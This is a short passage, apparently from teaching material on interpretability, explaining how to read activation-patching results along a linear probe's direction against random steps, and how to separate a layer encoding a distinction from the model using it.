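If patching along the probe's direction restores half the difference over many pairs and random steps restore almost none, students have evidence that the model's answers depend on that direction at that layer. If the probe is 95% accurate on balanced statements but the patch restores only 3%, they should report that the layer encodes the distinction but that this patch gave little evidence that the model uses it. They could then try other layers, or patch several at once in case the distinction is encoded in more than one.
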